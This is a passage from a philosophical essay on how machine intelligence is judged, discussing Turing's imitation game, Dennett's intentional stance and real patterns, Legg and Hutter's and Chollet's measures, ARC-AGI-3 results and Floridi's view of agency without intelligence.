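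She also rejects the philosopher James Moor's suggestion that success in the game is good evidence of a certain kind of information processing inside the machine. Turing did not expect anyone to find thinking by looking inside. He said in a 1952 radio discussion that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

### The case for the behaviourist reading

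A behaviourist can reply that the test measures the contestant even though it records the interrogator's reactions, just as a wine tasting tests the wine even though the organisers record the tasters' responses. A single gullible interrogator could give a misleading result, but Turing suggested using a number of them and compiling statistics. The human contestant can then serve as a control, and hiding both contestants ensures that the interrogators judge only their answers. Turing also pointed out that examiners already use a version of the game with only one contestant, the viva voce, to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The examiner's reaction matters there only as a guide to the student. In the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman took the rules to mean that "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes", and Turing agreed.

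The 1948 passage is more awkward for the behaviourist, but he can read it as a claim about psychology. Turing wrote about the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent, and our training might affect that without affecting whether it *is* intelligent. The philosopher Peter Millican reads the passage as a warning against prejudice. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, had already pointed out that Turing used "emotional" in more than one way. He called some objections to machine intelligence "purely emotional" because he thought they were irrational, but when he called intelligence an emotional concept, he meant that an observer's reactions help determine where it applies. In her 2022 paper, she uses this distinction against Millican and adds that if imagining intelligence were an error, it would be strange to build a test around an interrogator who does that.

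Her reading fits the 1948 report better than the behaviourist reading does. But the behaviourist reading fits much of the 1950 paper at least as well as hers, and that paper never calls intelligence an emotional concept. Turing may not have had a settled theory. In 1952 he said he didn't want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head.

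### Whether any verdict is as good as another

If a machine's intelligence depends partly on how an observer responds to it, judging the machine intelligent may look like a matter of taste. Bernardo Gonçalves, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the imitation game, argues that a decision is objective only if it depends solely on properties that a scientific instrument can measure. He thinks a concept of intelligence that depends on observers' responses would have been useless to Turing, who wanted to build an intelligent machine, and would have given him a reason to build a machine that merely deceived people.

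Proudfoot replies that a judgement can also be objective by being free from personal bias, and that the game protects against bias. The interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side, so a tendency to see minds everywhere should help both equally. Interrogators also hate being caught mistaking a machine for a person, which made them extremely suspicious in the early years of the Loebner contest, an annual chatbot competition. An engineer building an intelligent machine needs some way of telling when she has succeeded, even if it doesn't tell her how to succeed. These replies answer the charge that any judgement of intelligence is as good as another. They are less convincing about deception, because a builder can study what average interrogators look for and supply it.

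Shlomo Danziger, another interpreter of Turing, thinks that what mattered to Turing was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. Proudfoot objects that Turing called it absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll. Turing also expected the public to admit only grudgingly that a machine could do all sorts of things, and in 1952 he imagined people adding, "but I wouldn't call it thinking". Proudfoot thinks the response of an average interrogator during the game is what counts, whatever society says afterwards.

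The comparison with colour fails when observers disagree, however. If two people disagree about the colour of a coat, we trust the one who saw it in better light. Turing's game instead excludes the verdicts of the people who know most about machines. The practical reason is that an expert might recognise a machine by its quirks without considering whether it was intelligent. But the man in the 1948 example who found out the rules had learned something true about the machine, and it isn't obvious why his verdict should count for less than that of someone who hadn't.

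### Turing and Dennett on prediction

Suppose that judging a machine intelligent involves taking the intentional stance toward it. Dennett argues that the stance is justified because it lets us predict what the machine will do. But Turing thought that we are less tempted to see intelligence in a machine when we can predict its behavior. So it seems that the better the stance works, the less intelligent the machine will look.

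The obvious way to reconcile Turing and Dennett is to say that they mean different kinds of prediction. Turing's observer has found out the rules and predicts from the program, while Dennett's chess player predicts from the goals and information she attributes to the program. When White foresees that the pawn will take her knight, she assumes that the program plays sensibly, and being right gives her no reason to abandon that assumption.

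The 1950 paper supports this reconciliation. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it, but may still be able to partly predict its behaviour. He didn't suggest that this would make the machine any less intelligent. He also didn't think unpredictability was enough to make a machine intelligent. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies its answer to an untried number. Hardly anyone would call that program intelligent. Turing suggested that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the complete discipline of a calculation, without becoming random or going round in pointless loops. An observer might then predict what a machine will achieve and still be surprised by how it does so, much as Yudkowsky's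 passenger expects to reach the airport but can't predict the turns.

Some cases don't fit so neatly. An adult playing noughts and crosses can predict most of a competent program's moves from its goal, without seeing its code, and she probably won't think it very intelligent. Because the game is easy for her, predicting from goals removes the temptation to see intelligence. A six-year-old who keeps losing might be more impressed, as we would expect from Turing's remark about training. A person can also know the rules a program follows and still be unable to predict what it will do. Turing said that machines often surprised him, and he thought it a fallacy to suppose that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A programmer whose own chess program beats him may have to ask what it is trying to do, just as any other opponent would.

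The hardest case is B, the operator of the paper machine. He works out every move from the rules, but he is also a chess player and can see when a move wins a piece for nothing. Dennett would say that the intentional stance still works for B even though he knows the rules. Turing's remark implies that B will feel little inclination to call the moves intelligent. Dennett and Turing could both be right, because the stance can work for B whether or not he feels that inclination. Their views conflict only if observers' responses are part of what makes something intelligent, which Proudfoot thinks Turing believed.

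### The AI effect

The AI effect is people's tendency to stop calling an achievement intelligent once they understand how a machine does it. Turing described something like it in 1950. He wrote that explaining how a machine could do some supposedly human thing makes little impression, because people think a mechanical method must be "really rather base". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said of Deep Blue, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Proudfoot presents this remark as his reaction to Kasparov's defeat in 1997, but the newspaper article she cites is dated February 1996.

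Withdrawing praise for a program after learning how it works is sometimes right and sometimes a mistake. Suppose White assumed that the program took her knight to restore the balance of pieces. If she learns that it recaptures with a pawn whenever it can, even when this loses the game, then her assumption was false and she is right to withdraw her praise. But she might instead learn that the program compared the positions that would follow from each of its 29 moves and chose the best. This method is just as mechanical, but it confirms her assumption, so she would be wrong to withdraw her praise simply because she now knows the method.

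Turing compared the mind to an onion. When we find a mechanical explanation for one of the mind's operations, we say that the operation isn't the real mind, only a skin to strip off. Then we find another skin underneath. If we carry on, we may reach the real mind or a last skin with nothing in it. If there is nothing in it, the whole mind is mechanical, and anyone who refuses to call a mechanism intelligent must also deny that people are intelligent. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, makes a similar point about the complaint that language models only stitch together likely sequences of words. It is just as true, on this view, that human brains only fire neurons.

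Hofstadter's remark is more defensible than a general prejudice against mechanism, because he changed his mind about chess. People who are good at chess can also do many other things, so it was natural to treat skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue had the skill without the other abilities. This was a reason to stop treating chess as a sign of those abilities, but not to deny that the machine had solved a hard problem. Hofstadter's reaction is also only one man's, and only experiments can show how far learning the mechanism changes people's judgments of intelligence.

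### Language models in the imitation game

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, separate from his criterion. People nevertheless often quote it as the pass mark.

The strongest published result for a language model comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which used a three-party game like Turing's. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model prompted to adopt a persona, to be the human in 73 per cent of games. This was well above Jones and Bergen's threshold for passing, which is a rate not significantly below 50 per cent. Interrogators who couldn't tell the two contestants apart would have chosen each about half the time, so they evidently noticed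 some difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Machines have done less well in other games. In an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. *Who are you?* also describes a much larger online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a language model with a persona. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of games with a model. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises the online game as a very simple version of the test in which people do badly. It makes most of the same criticisms of Jones and Bergen's work with GPT-4, although those games lasted five minutes.

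In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, with three players, no time limit and a man imitating a woman as the benchmark. Only one participant mistook the language model, GPT-4, for the human. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suspects that shorter limits explain the earlier successes. That may be right, but GPT-4 is also an older model than GPT-4.5, which Jones and Bergen used to get their 73 per cent result, so we can't attribute the difference to time alone.

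Someone who accepts Proudfoot's formula would need to know which of these games to count. As she notes, Turing didn't say how long the game should last or how many times to play it. If a few minutes are enough, GPT-4.5 has a good claim to have met the criterion. If interrogators can take as long as they like, GPT-4 has failed and we don't yet know whether GPT-4.5 would pass.

The formula requires the machine to appear intelligent, but the interrogators in the experiments had to decide which contestant was human. A model that instantly multiplied two ten-figure numbers would lose the game because it would seem cleverer than most people. A persona might help a model pass partly by making it seem less capable.

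An interrogator who mistakes a machine for a person will credit it with thought, following what Turing calls the "polite convention that everyone thinks". She will assume that it understands her questions and has reasons for its answers. She has then taken the intentional stance toward a program without knowing that it is one, so her mistake can't show whether someone who knows it is a program must attribute beliefs and goals to it before judging it intelligent. The researcher who counts the wrong guesses can decide whether the machine passed without attributing beliefs or goals to it.

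Rapaport argues that, among people who know they are dealing with a language model, non-experts tend to treat it as intelligent, while some experts deny that such models have passed a Turing test at all. The experts' doubts come partly from knowing how the models work, which seems to fit Turing's point about training, and partly from finding important aspects of cognition missing from the models' text. Rapaport thinks that whether we take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, because people who see a model as intelligent are inclined to accept its output at face value.

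## Judging intelligence without attributing beliefs or desires

Critics of the judgement claim think we can judge intelligence much as a researcher scores an imitation game. In their view, we rank systems by what they achieve or how they work, and neither ranking requires us to attribute beliefs or desires to a system.

### Chess ratings

Chess ratings are the simplest example of ranking by results. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives every player a number and uses the difference between two players' numbers to predict how they will do against each other. If their ratings are A and B, the first player's expected score per game is

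E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Suppose one chess engine is rated 3,500 and another is rated 3,300. Then (B − A) / 400 is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.32, and E is about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger engine should score about 76 points, perhaps by winning 60, drawing 32 and losing 8. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiplier is 10, the stronger engine gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

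The clerk who keeps the ratings needs only the players' names and results. She doesn't need to know how the pieces move, let alone what either engine is trying to do. Her forecasts resemble Yudkowsky's confidence that Kasparov would win, except that she bases them on a record of past games.

A chess rating measures only strength at chess, however, and few people would call an engine intelligent for that alone. The critic needs a measure that covers many tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses a proposal to compare AI systems in pairs across a broad range of tasks, much as chess ratings compare players. Legg and Hutter say the difficulty is choosing the tasks and deciding how much each should count.

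### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, but a good player would notice if the coins were biased and change her guess.

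Their formal measure adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

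Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to specify and another takes 10, though real ones would take far more. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the complicated environment and none in the simple one adds about 0.001 to its score, while a learner that gets half the reward in the simple environment and none in the complicated one adds about 0.06. For this reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

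The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and nobody can compute K exactly. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to use the measure, but they concern how to weigh different achievements, and solving them would not require a view about what the agent believes.

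The word "goals" in Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require us to attribute desires to the agent, though a defender of the judgement claim may point to it. Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is to maximise its reward, but the environment determines what earns a reward, so a tester who wants to set a different goal changes the environment rather than the agent. The formula applies to any rule for choosing actions, even one that ignores everything it observes and outputs the digits of the square root of *e*. We could give such a program a poor score without supposing that it wanted a better one.

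Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply the reward is artificial. The universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and in people the reward is internal, such as the pain of touching something hot. They considered making the reward part of the agent, but an agent with complete control over its own rewards could always give itself the maximum, which would make its score meaningless. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which they include in the environment for convenience.

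### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from what it had met before. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure because skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

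Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. Chollet's definition ranks the first program higher, even though the two now play equally well. The definition also explains why Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is such weak evidence of the machine's own intelligence, since engineers had built in much of its skill. A tester who applies the definition needs to know a system's history as well as its performance, but she can count the hands a program has played without assuming it has beliefs about them.

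### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI benchmarks put Chollet's definition into practice. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it must work out how each game works and what it has to do to finish a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for puzzle skill. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

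OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9 per cent with another. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

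ARC Prize called this a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most problems people face. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the statement as a refusal to draw OpenAI's conclusion, and quotes the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

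The refusal supports the critics of the judgement claim at least as well as the praise does. ARC Prize withheld the title because the games cover too narrow a range of tasks, not because Astra lacks beliefs or doesn't really want to finish a level. Success at a wide enough range would presumably remove the objection.

The score measures how efficiently Astra completed these games with a particular harness, and we can compare Astra with other models that used the same harness. We can't infer from the score alone how well Astra would do at other kinds of problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that a test of this type may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

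The score also does not separate the model from its set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress long conversations. Chess ratings have the same limitation, because an engine plays better on a faster computer.

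Critics say we can judge intelligence without attributing goals to a system, and this seems to hold even for "goal-setting", which ARC Prize lists among the abilities its games test. A game's designers decide which final state counts as success. The system has to discover that state and reach it, and software can record whether it did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Chollet's definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals.

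### Judging by how a system works

Judging intelligence by results alone can lead to verdicts that many people find hard to accept. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, it would score highly by definition, and they "simply do not care" how it did so. Anyone who thinks the machine isn't intelligent, however well it performs, must be judging it by something other than its performance.

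We need not examine a machine's beliefs to judge its intelligence. Legg and Hutter mention a proposal that a machine taking the Turing test should have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude a table with a separate entry for every question. An engineer could look for compression from the design stance, by comparing the size of the program with the number of cases it handles.

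ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that both scored under half a per cent. The foundation studied them because a benchmark usually shows only whether a model passed or failed. It later gave Astra a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. The programs show that Astra had a method and wasn't just trying moves until something worked.

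The critics' case is weaker here than it was for results. During another game, Astra wrote a note recording the turn number, its player's position, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. The note is about something, it could be false, and it guides what Astra does next. McCarthy would probably call it a belief, even if an engineer called it something else. Critics can reply that a satellite navigation unit also stores a van's position, and that we can admire its route-finding algorithm without deciding whether the unit believes anything. That seems right, but to explain why a method is clever, we usually have to say what its stored information represents and what the method is for. This brings us close to the intentional stance, whatever terms we use.

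### The player who always loses

Defenders of the judgement claim reply that even scoring a system on its results presupposes a goal, because intelligent behaviour is behaviour that is good relative to some goal. A chess program that loses every game would be rated lowest, but the same program might be brilliant if the aim were to lose.

Whether a chess program that always loses is brilliant depends on its opponents. A program that moved at random would lose to a grandmaster, but losing to someone who is also trying to lose is much harder. Chess composers set problems called selfmates, in which White must force an unwilling Black to deliver checkmate. A program that could do this in game after game would have to look ahead as carefully as a strong player does, even though its losses would still put it last in the ratings.

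In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) studied a mathematical version of this puzzle. They extended Legg and Hutter's measure to environments that punish agents with negative rewards, then gave each agent a twin that responds to punishments as the original responds to rewards, and vice versa. If we measure complexity in a language that treats rewards and punishments symmetrically, the twin's score is exactly the negative of the original's. An agent that ignores rewards and punishments scores zero.

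We might read the twin's negative score as a sign of stupidity, or we might ignore the minus sign. Alexander and Hutter compare the twin to someone who answers every question in a true-false test wrongly, which is as hard as answering every question correctly. Someone who guessed on a 100-question test would get about half the answers right, and her chance of getting them all wrong would be less than one in 10^30. So we might give her the benefit of the doubt and assume that she meant to answer wrongly. They quote Socrates's similar point that an ignorant person who tries to lie will often tell the truth by accident, while a wise one can lie consistently. They don't choose between the two measures. The signed score measures performance, and its absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

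Giving an agent the "benefit of the doubt" doesn't attribute desires to it, because we can drop the sign of its score without deciding what it wants. A tester can see that a score is far from zero without knowing whether the agent seeks punishment or a programmer typed a minus instead of a plus. In both cases the agent's behaviour depends systematically on what brings rewards. Alexander and Hutter add that somebody who knew that an agent's score was negative could get the same benefit from it as from its twin by reversing the rewards.

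We therefore need a goal to assess the losing program, but the goal can be the tester's. She can report that the program is bad at winning and very good at losing without saying that it wants to do either.

A tester who doesn't know which standard to apply will find it harder to judge a player without considering the player's own goal. Suppose a father loses at chess to his six-year-old daughter by leaving his queen where she can just about work out how to take it. He looks like a poor player if the tester judges him on winning, and also if the tester judges him on losing quickly, since he could have lost much sooner. His play looks clever only to someone who realises that he wants his daughter to find the move herself. The tester could add "letting a child discover a good move" to the list of goals, but would probably think of it only after asking what the father was trying to do. With a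 chess engine or a route planner, we usually know the relevant goal because we set the task. The defender's reply gets stronger as systems have more freedom to choose what they work on.

To judge a player's intelligence, an observer also needs to know what information the player had. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but she doesn't know that the questioner will shoot her if she says yes to this one. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that yes was the most intelligent choice "given what you know", although it wasn't the most successful.

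That phrase appears to attribute knowledge to the player, but in the formal version the tester has a record of everything the player has observed, received and done so far. She can work out which reply does best on average in games that begin with that record, and the answer will be yes. This procedure replaces the player's knowledge with the record and the single outcome with an average. It requires many games or a precise description of them. Someone who sees one player make one surprising choice has neither, and may have no practical way to judge it except by asking what the player knew and wanted.

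### Reading an output as an answer

Defenders can also argue that we take the intentional stance as soon as we mark an output right or wrong. Turing's witness replied to an addition problem with a number that was 100 too low. That number is wrong only if we read it as an answer to the problem rather than as a row of shapes on paper, and reading it as an answer looks like treating whoever produced it as meaning something by it.

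This argument has little force where a tester doesn't need to interpret anything. For example, a program can check whether a level of ARC-AGI-3 has ended or whether a chess king is in checkmate. The argument has much more force when the outputs are essays or explanations, because a person or another program has to work out what they mean before grading them.

We can interpret an output without attributing a belief to its source. For example, we say that a thermometer is wrong by two degrees. An examiner can mark a written answer correct without deciding whether the candidate believed it, guessed it or copied it from her neighbour, because the words mean the same in each case. Marking therefore requires only what philosophers call derived meaning, which is meaning that users give to the output.

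It is less clear that a system can be intelligent if its outputs have meaning only because people interpret them. Suppose an examiner finds out that a candidate copied a correct answer. He can leave it marked as correct, but he will stop treating it as evidence of her ability. Someone who thinks intelligence requires beliefs would say this is because she didn't know the answer. A critic of that view would say it is because she would do badly on new questions if she had nobody to copy from, which is a prediction about her results. These explanations lead to different verdicts only if a candidate would do well on every new question without copying and still not understand any of her answers.

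We might be able to judge language models intelligent without attributing beliefs or desires to them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols come to be about things in the world. If so, they produce useful answers without solving it.

### Floridi on action without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that machines can succeed without understanding anything, and that we should not call their success intelligence. He says that language models "do not think, reason or understand". They work statistically on the form of a text, while people work with its meaning, but the results are often similar. He concludes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence", and calls this *Agere sine Intelligere*, or acting without understanding.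 He uses "agency" to include the ability to learn to act more effectively, which an artificial agent can have and a sea wave cannot.

Floridi agrees with Legg and Hutter that a machine might perform well without understanding. Legg and Hutter think intelligence consists of success in enough environments, and that understanding matters only if it affects performance. Floridi, however, thinks we can no longer infer intelligence from such success, which used to come only from agents that people took to be natural or supernatural. If he is right, the dispatcher's delivery figures show only that the route planner is effective. He also disagrees with List, who thinks calling a system an agent involves treating it as having beliefs and goals.

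Some of Floridi's evidence in 2023 came from language models' mistakes. ChatGPT summarised *The Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student would, but gave a foolish reply when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He called the models fragile because their performance collapses suddenly when they fail. Such evidence dates quickly, as he recognised when he remarked that the models keep learning. Astra's results on unfamiliar games make it harder to argue that such systems can only rearrange what they have seen.

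Floridi's main argument doesn't depend on those mistakes. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of a later lecture, still describes AI systems as acting effectively "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". But if excellent results are compatible with a complete lack of understanding, no test score could show that he is wrong. Legg and Hutter say it isn't clear how to define understanding if its presence has no measurable effects. Floridi can answer that the difference is in how the systems work, since they process form without meaning. He would then have to show that Astra's note about facing west has meaning only for the people who read it.

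His position partly supports the judgement claim, because anyone who shares his view of intelligence must credit a system with understanding before calling it intelligent. But he doesn't think we need mental terms to assess what AI systems can do. The lecture announcement says we should ask what kind of agents these systems are and what their growing presence demands of us, instead of debating whether AI "really" thinks.

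## The objection that a useful attribution is not a mind

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a program may want, like Floridi, to set aside the debate about whether it really thinks. But critics suspect that such people settle the debate without noticing, because they soon move from saying that we must treat the program as having beliefs to saying that it has them.

Having to treat something as if it had beliefs and goals doesn't show that it has them. In *True Believers*, Dennett recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Thinking this way helped the electrician see that he could protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious path. Suppose he could never grasp the physics and had no other way to do his job. He would then have to treat lightning as wanting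 things, but it still wouldn't have desires.

An observer's need to attribute beliefs and goals to a system therefore shows that the system has a mind only if we add another premise. Dennett's 1971 paper doesn't add one. He left open whether the chess computer really has beliefs, and he described the decision to take the intentional stance as pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself. Objecting that the computer may have no beliefs doesn't challenge this position, because Dennett had already granted the possibility and the computer's opponent can predict its moves either way. The objection does challenge interpretivism, which supplies the missing premise by holding that to have beliefs is to be predictable from the intentional stance.

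### Interpretivism in *True Believers*

Dennett starts from two views of belief that people usually take to be the only options. One compares having a belief to having a virus. The other compares it to having style or talent, so a careful answer to whether someone has a particular belief begins with "well, it all depends on what you're interested in". Dennett thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by using the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts behavior. Believing that a bridge is closed then means being a system whose behavior is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

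Dennett uses astrology to explain how predictive success could be an objective matter. Suppose that predictions from dates of birth worked well for some people and not for others. Dennett would call the first group "astrological systems", and it would be a fact that astrology worked on them, whoever tried it. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people, but the intentional stance does work on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. A critic can grant this and still ask why being predictable in this way should amount to having beliefs, since astrology's success in predicting somebody's life wouldn't by itself show that the stars governed it.

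Dennett replies partly that nobody has a better way to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as having them. He says the attempt would never end unless somebody ended it by decree. He also argues that his criterion demands more than it seems to, which he illustrates by imagining improvements to a thermostat.

A simple thermostat has a state that we might describe as the belief that the room is too cold, but it has no concept of a room or of cold. If we connected the same mechanism to other equipment, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and the same state would then be about water or speed. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye to spot people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys fuel from the cheapest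 reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the mechanism more complicated and harder to move to another job. If somebody did move it, it would notice, and its states would change. Eventually we can't imagine it working anywhere else. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

Although interpretivism defines belief by predictability, Dennett thinks that only something with a rich internal organisation could be predictable in enough ways. He sees no single point at which a thermostat becomes a believer, only increasingly demanding connections with the world.

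One drawback of the theory is that there is sometimes no fact about what a person believes. Suppose a man insists that the ice on a pond is safe but never steps on it. If having a belief is like having a virus, he either believes the ice is safe or he doesn't, even if nobody can find out. Dennett says that when people contradict or deceive themselves, the intentional stance may yield no stable answer about what they believe, and that no hidden fact then settles the question. He compares asking what they really believe to asking for the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier.

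Dennett also distinguishes a pattern in people's behaviour from a pattern in their brains. He has no doubt that descriptions in terms of belief pick out a real pattern in behaviour. It is a further hypothesis that the brain contains a matching pattern, with a separate state for each belief and parts that correspond to the words of a sentence. He expects some version of this hypothesis to prove correct, but the pattern in behaviour would still exist if it were false.

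### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses printed frames of dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. He deliberately gets some dots wrong, more in some frames than in others. Reporting the colour of every dot in a frame would take 900 bits. According to Dennett, the data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than 900 bits, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself.

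Suppose nine dots are wrong and stating the rule for the bars takes 100 bits. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so listing the nine exceptions takes 90 bits. The whole frame then takes about 190 bits instead of 900. If 90 dots are wrong, listing them one by one takes 900 bits and saves nothing. But a better code can specify 90 scattered exceptions in about 420 bits, which brings the total to about 520, so there is still a pattern. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions take almost 900 bits under any code, and mentioning the bars no longer helps.

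Often we only care about the bars, and then it is enough to know that a quarter of the dots are wrong, without knowing which ones. Descriptions in terms of belief similarly leave out nearly everything about how a person's body moves, and they are sometimes wrong, but they contain what we usually want to know.

*Real Patterns* also uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. These rules determine everything that happens. A row of three cells, for example, becomes a column of three and then a row again. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, returns to its original shape after four ticks, having moved one cell diagonally.

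On a 200 by 200 grid, applying the rules for 400 ticks means updating 16 million cells. Someone who recognised a glider in empty space could instead divide 400 by four and predict that it would end up 100 cells further along the diagonal. Her prediction is correct even though no cell has moved and the rules contain nothing about gliders. It could still fail if other live cells in the glider's path destroyed it.

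A large enough configuration in the Game of Life can work as a computer, so it could in principle play chess. Dennett argues that an observer who realised it was playing chess could predict a great deal about the cells by working out the best move. In his view, beliefs are real in the way that gliders are. He also compares them to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that we take seriously because they help us describe real forces. He contrasts these with a useless mathematical point, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost.

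This is a good case for thinking the patterns are objective. It doesn't show that everything with a pattern has a mind, since a tide table also compresses a long record of water levels. For Dennett, the description that saves us work has to be in terms of beliefs and desires. Even lightning passes that test to a very small extent, so what counts as having a mind depends largely on how much predictive success he requires.

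Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far *Real Patterns* is committed to realism, and proposes a criterion with stronger commitments, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program should be able to carry out the interpretation.

### Why "eliminativist" is the wrong label

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls his view "mild realism", though the textbook section *The Intentional Stance* classes him as an eliminativist. He places himself in the middle of five positions, which range from Jerry Fodor's view that the pattern of belief must be a pattern of sentence-like structures in the brain to Paul Churchland's eliminative materialism, which denies that there are beliefs at all. Protevi (2016), in notes for a philosophy course, says that people usually call Dennett an instrumentalist, to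 distinguish him from both realists and eliminativists. That label is closer, but it fits the 1971 paper better than the later ones, in which he says that the patterns are there whether or not we care to see them.

The textbook ends by suggesting that we lose nothing if we suppose that neither machines nor people have "real intentionality". It is right to the extent that Dennett denies that people's thoughts have a special kind of meaning that no machine's states could have. This is his main disagreement with Searle.

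### The Chinese Room

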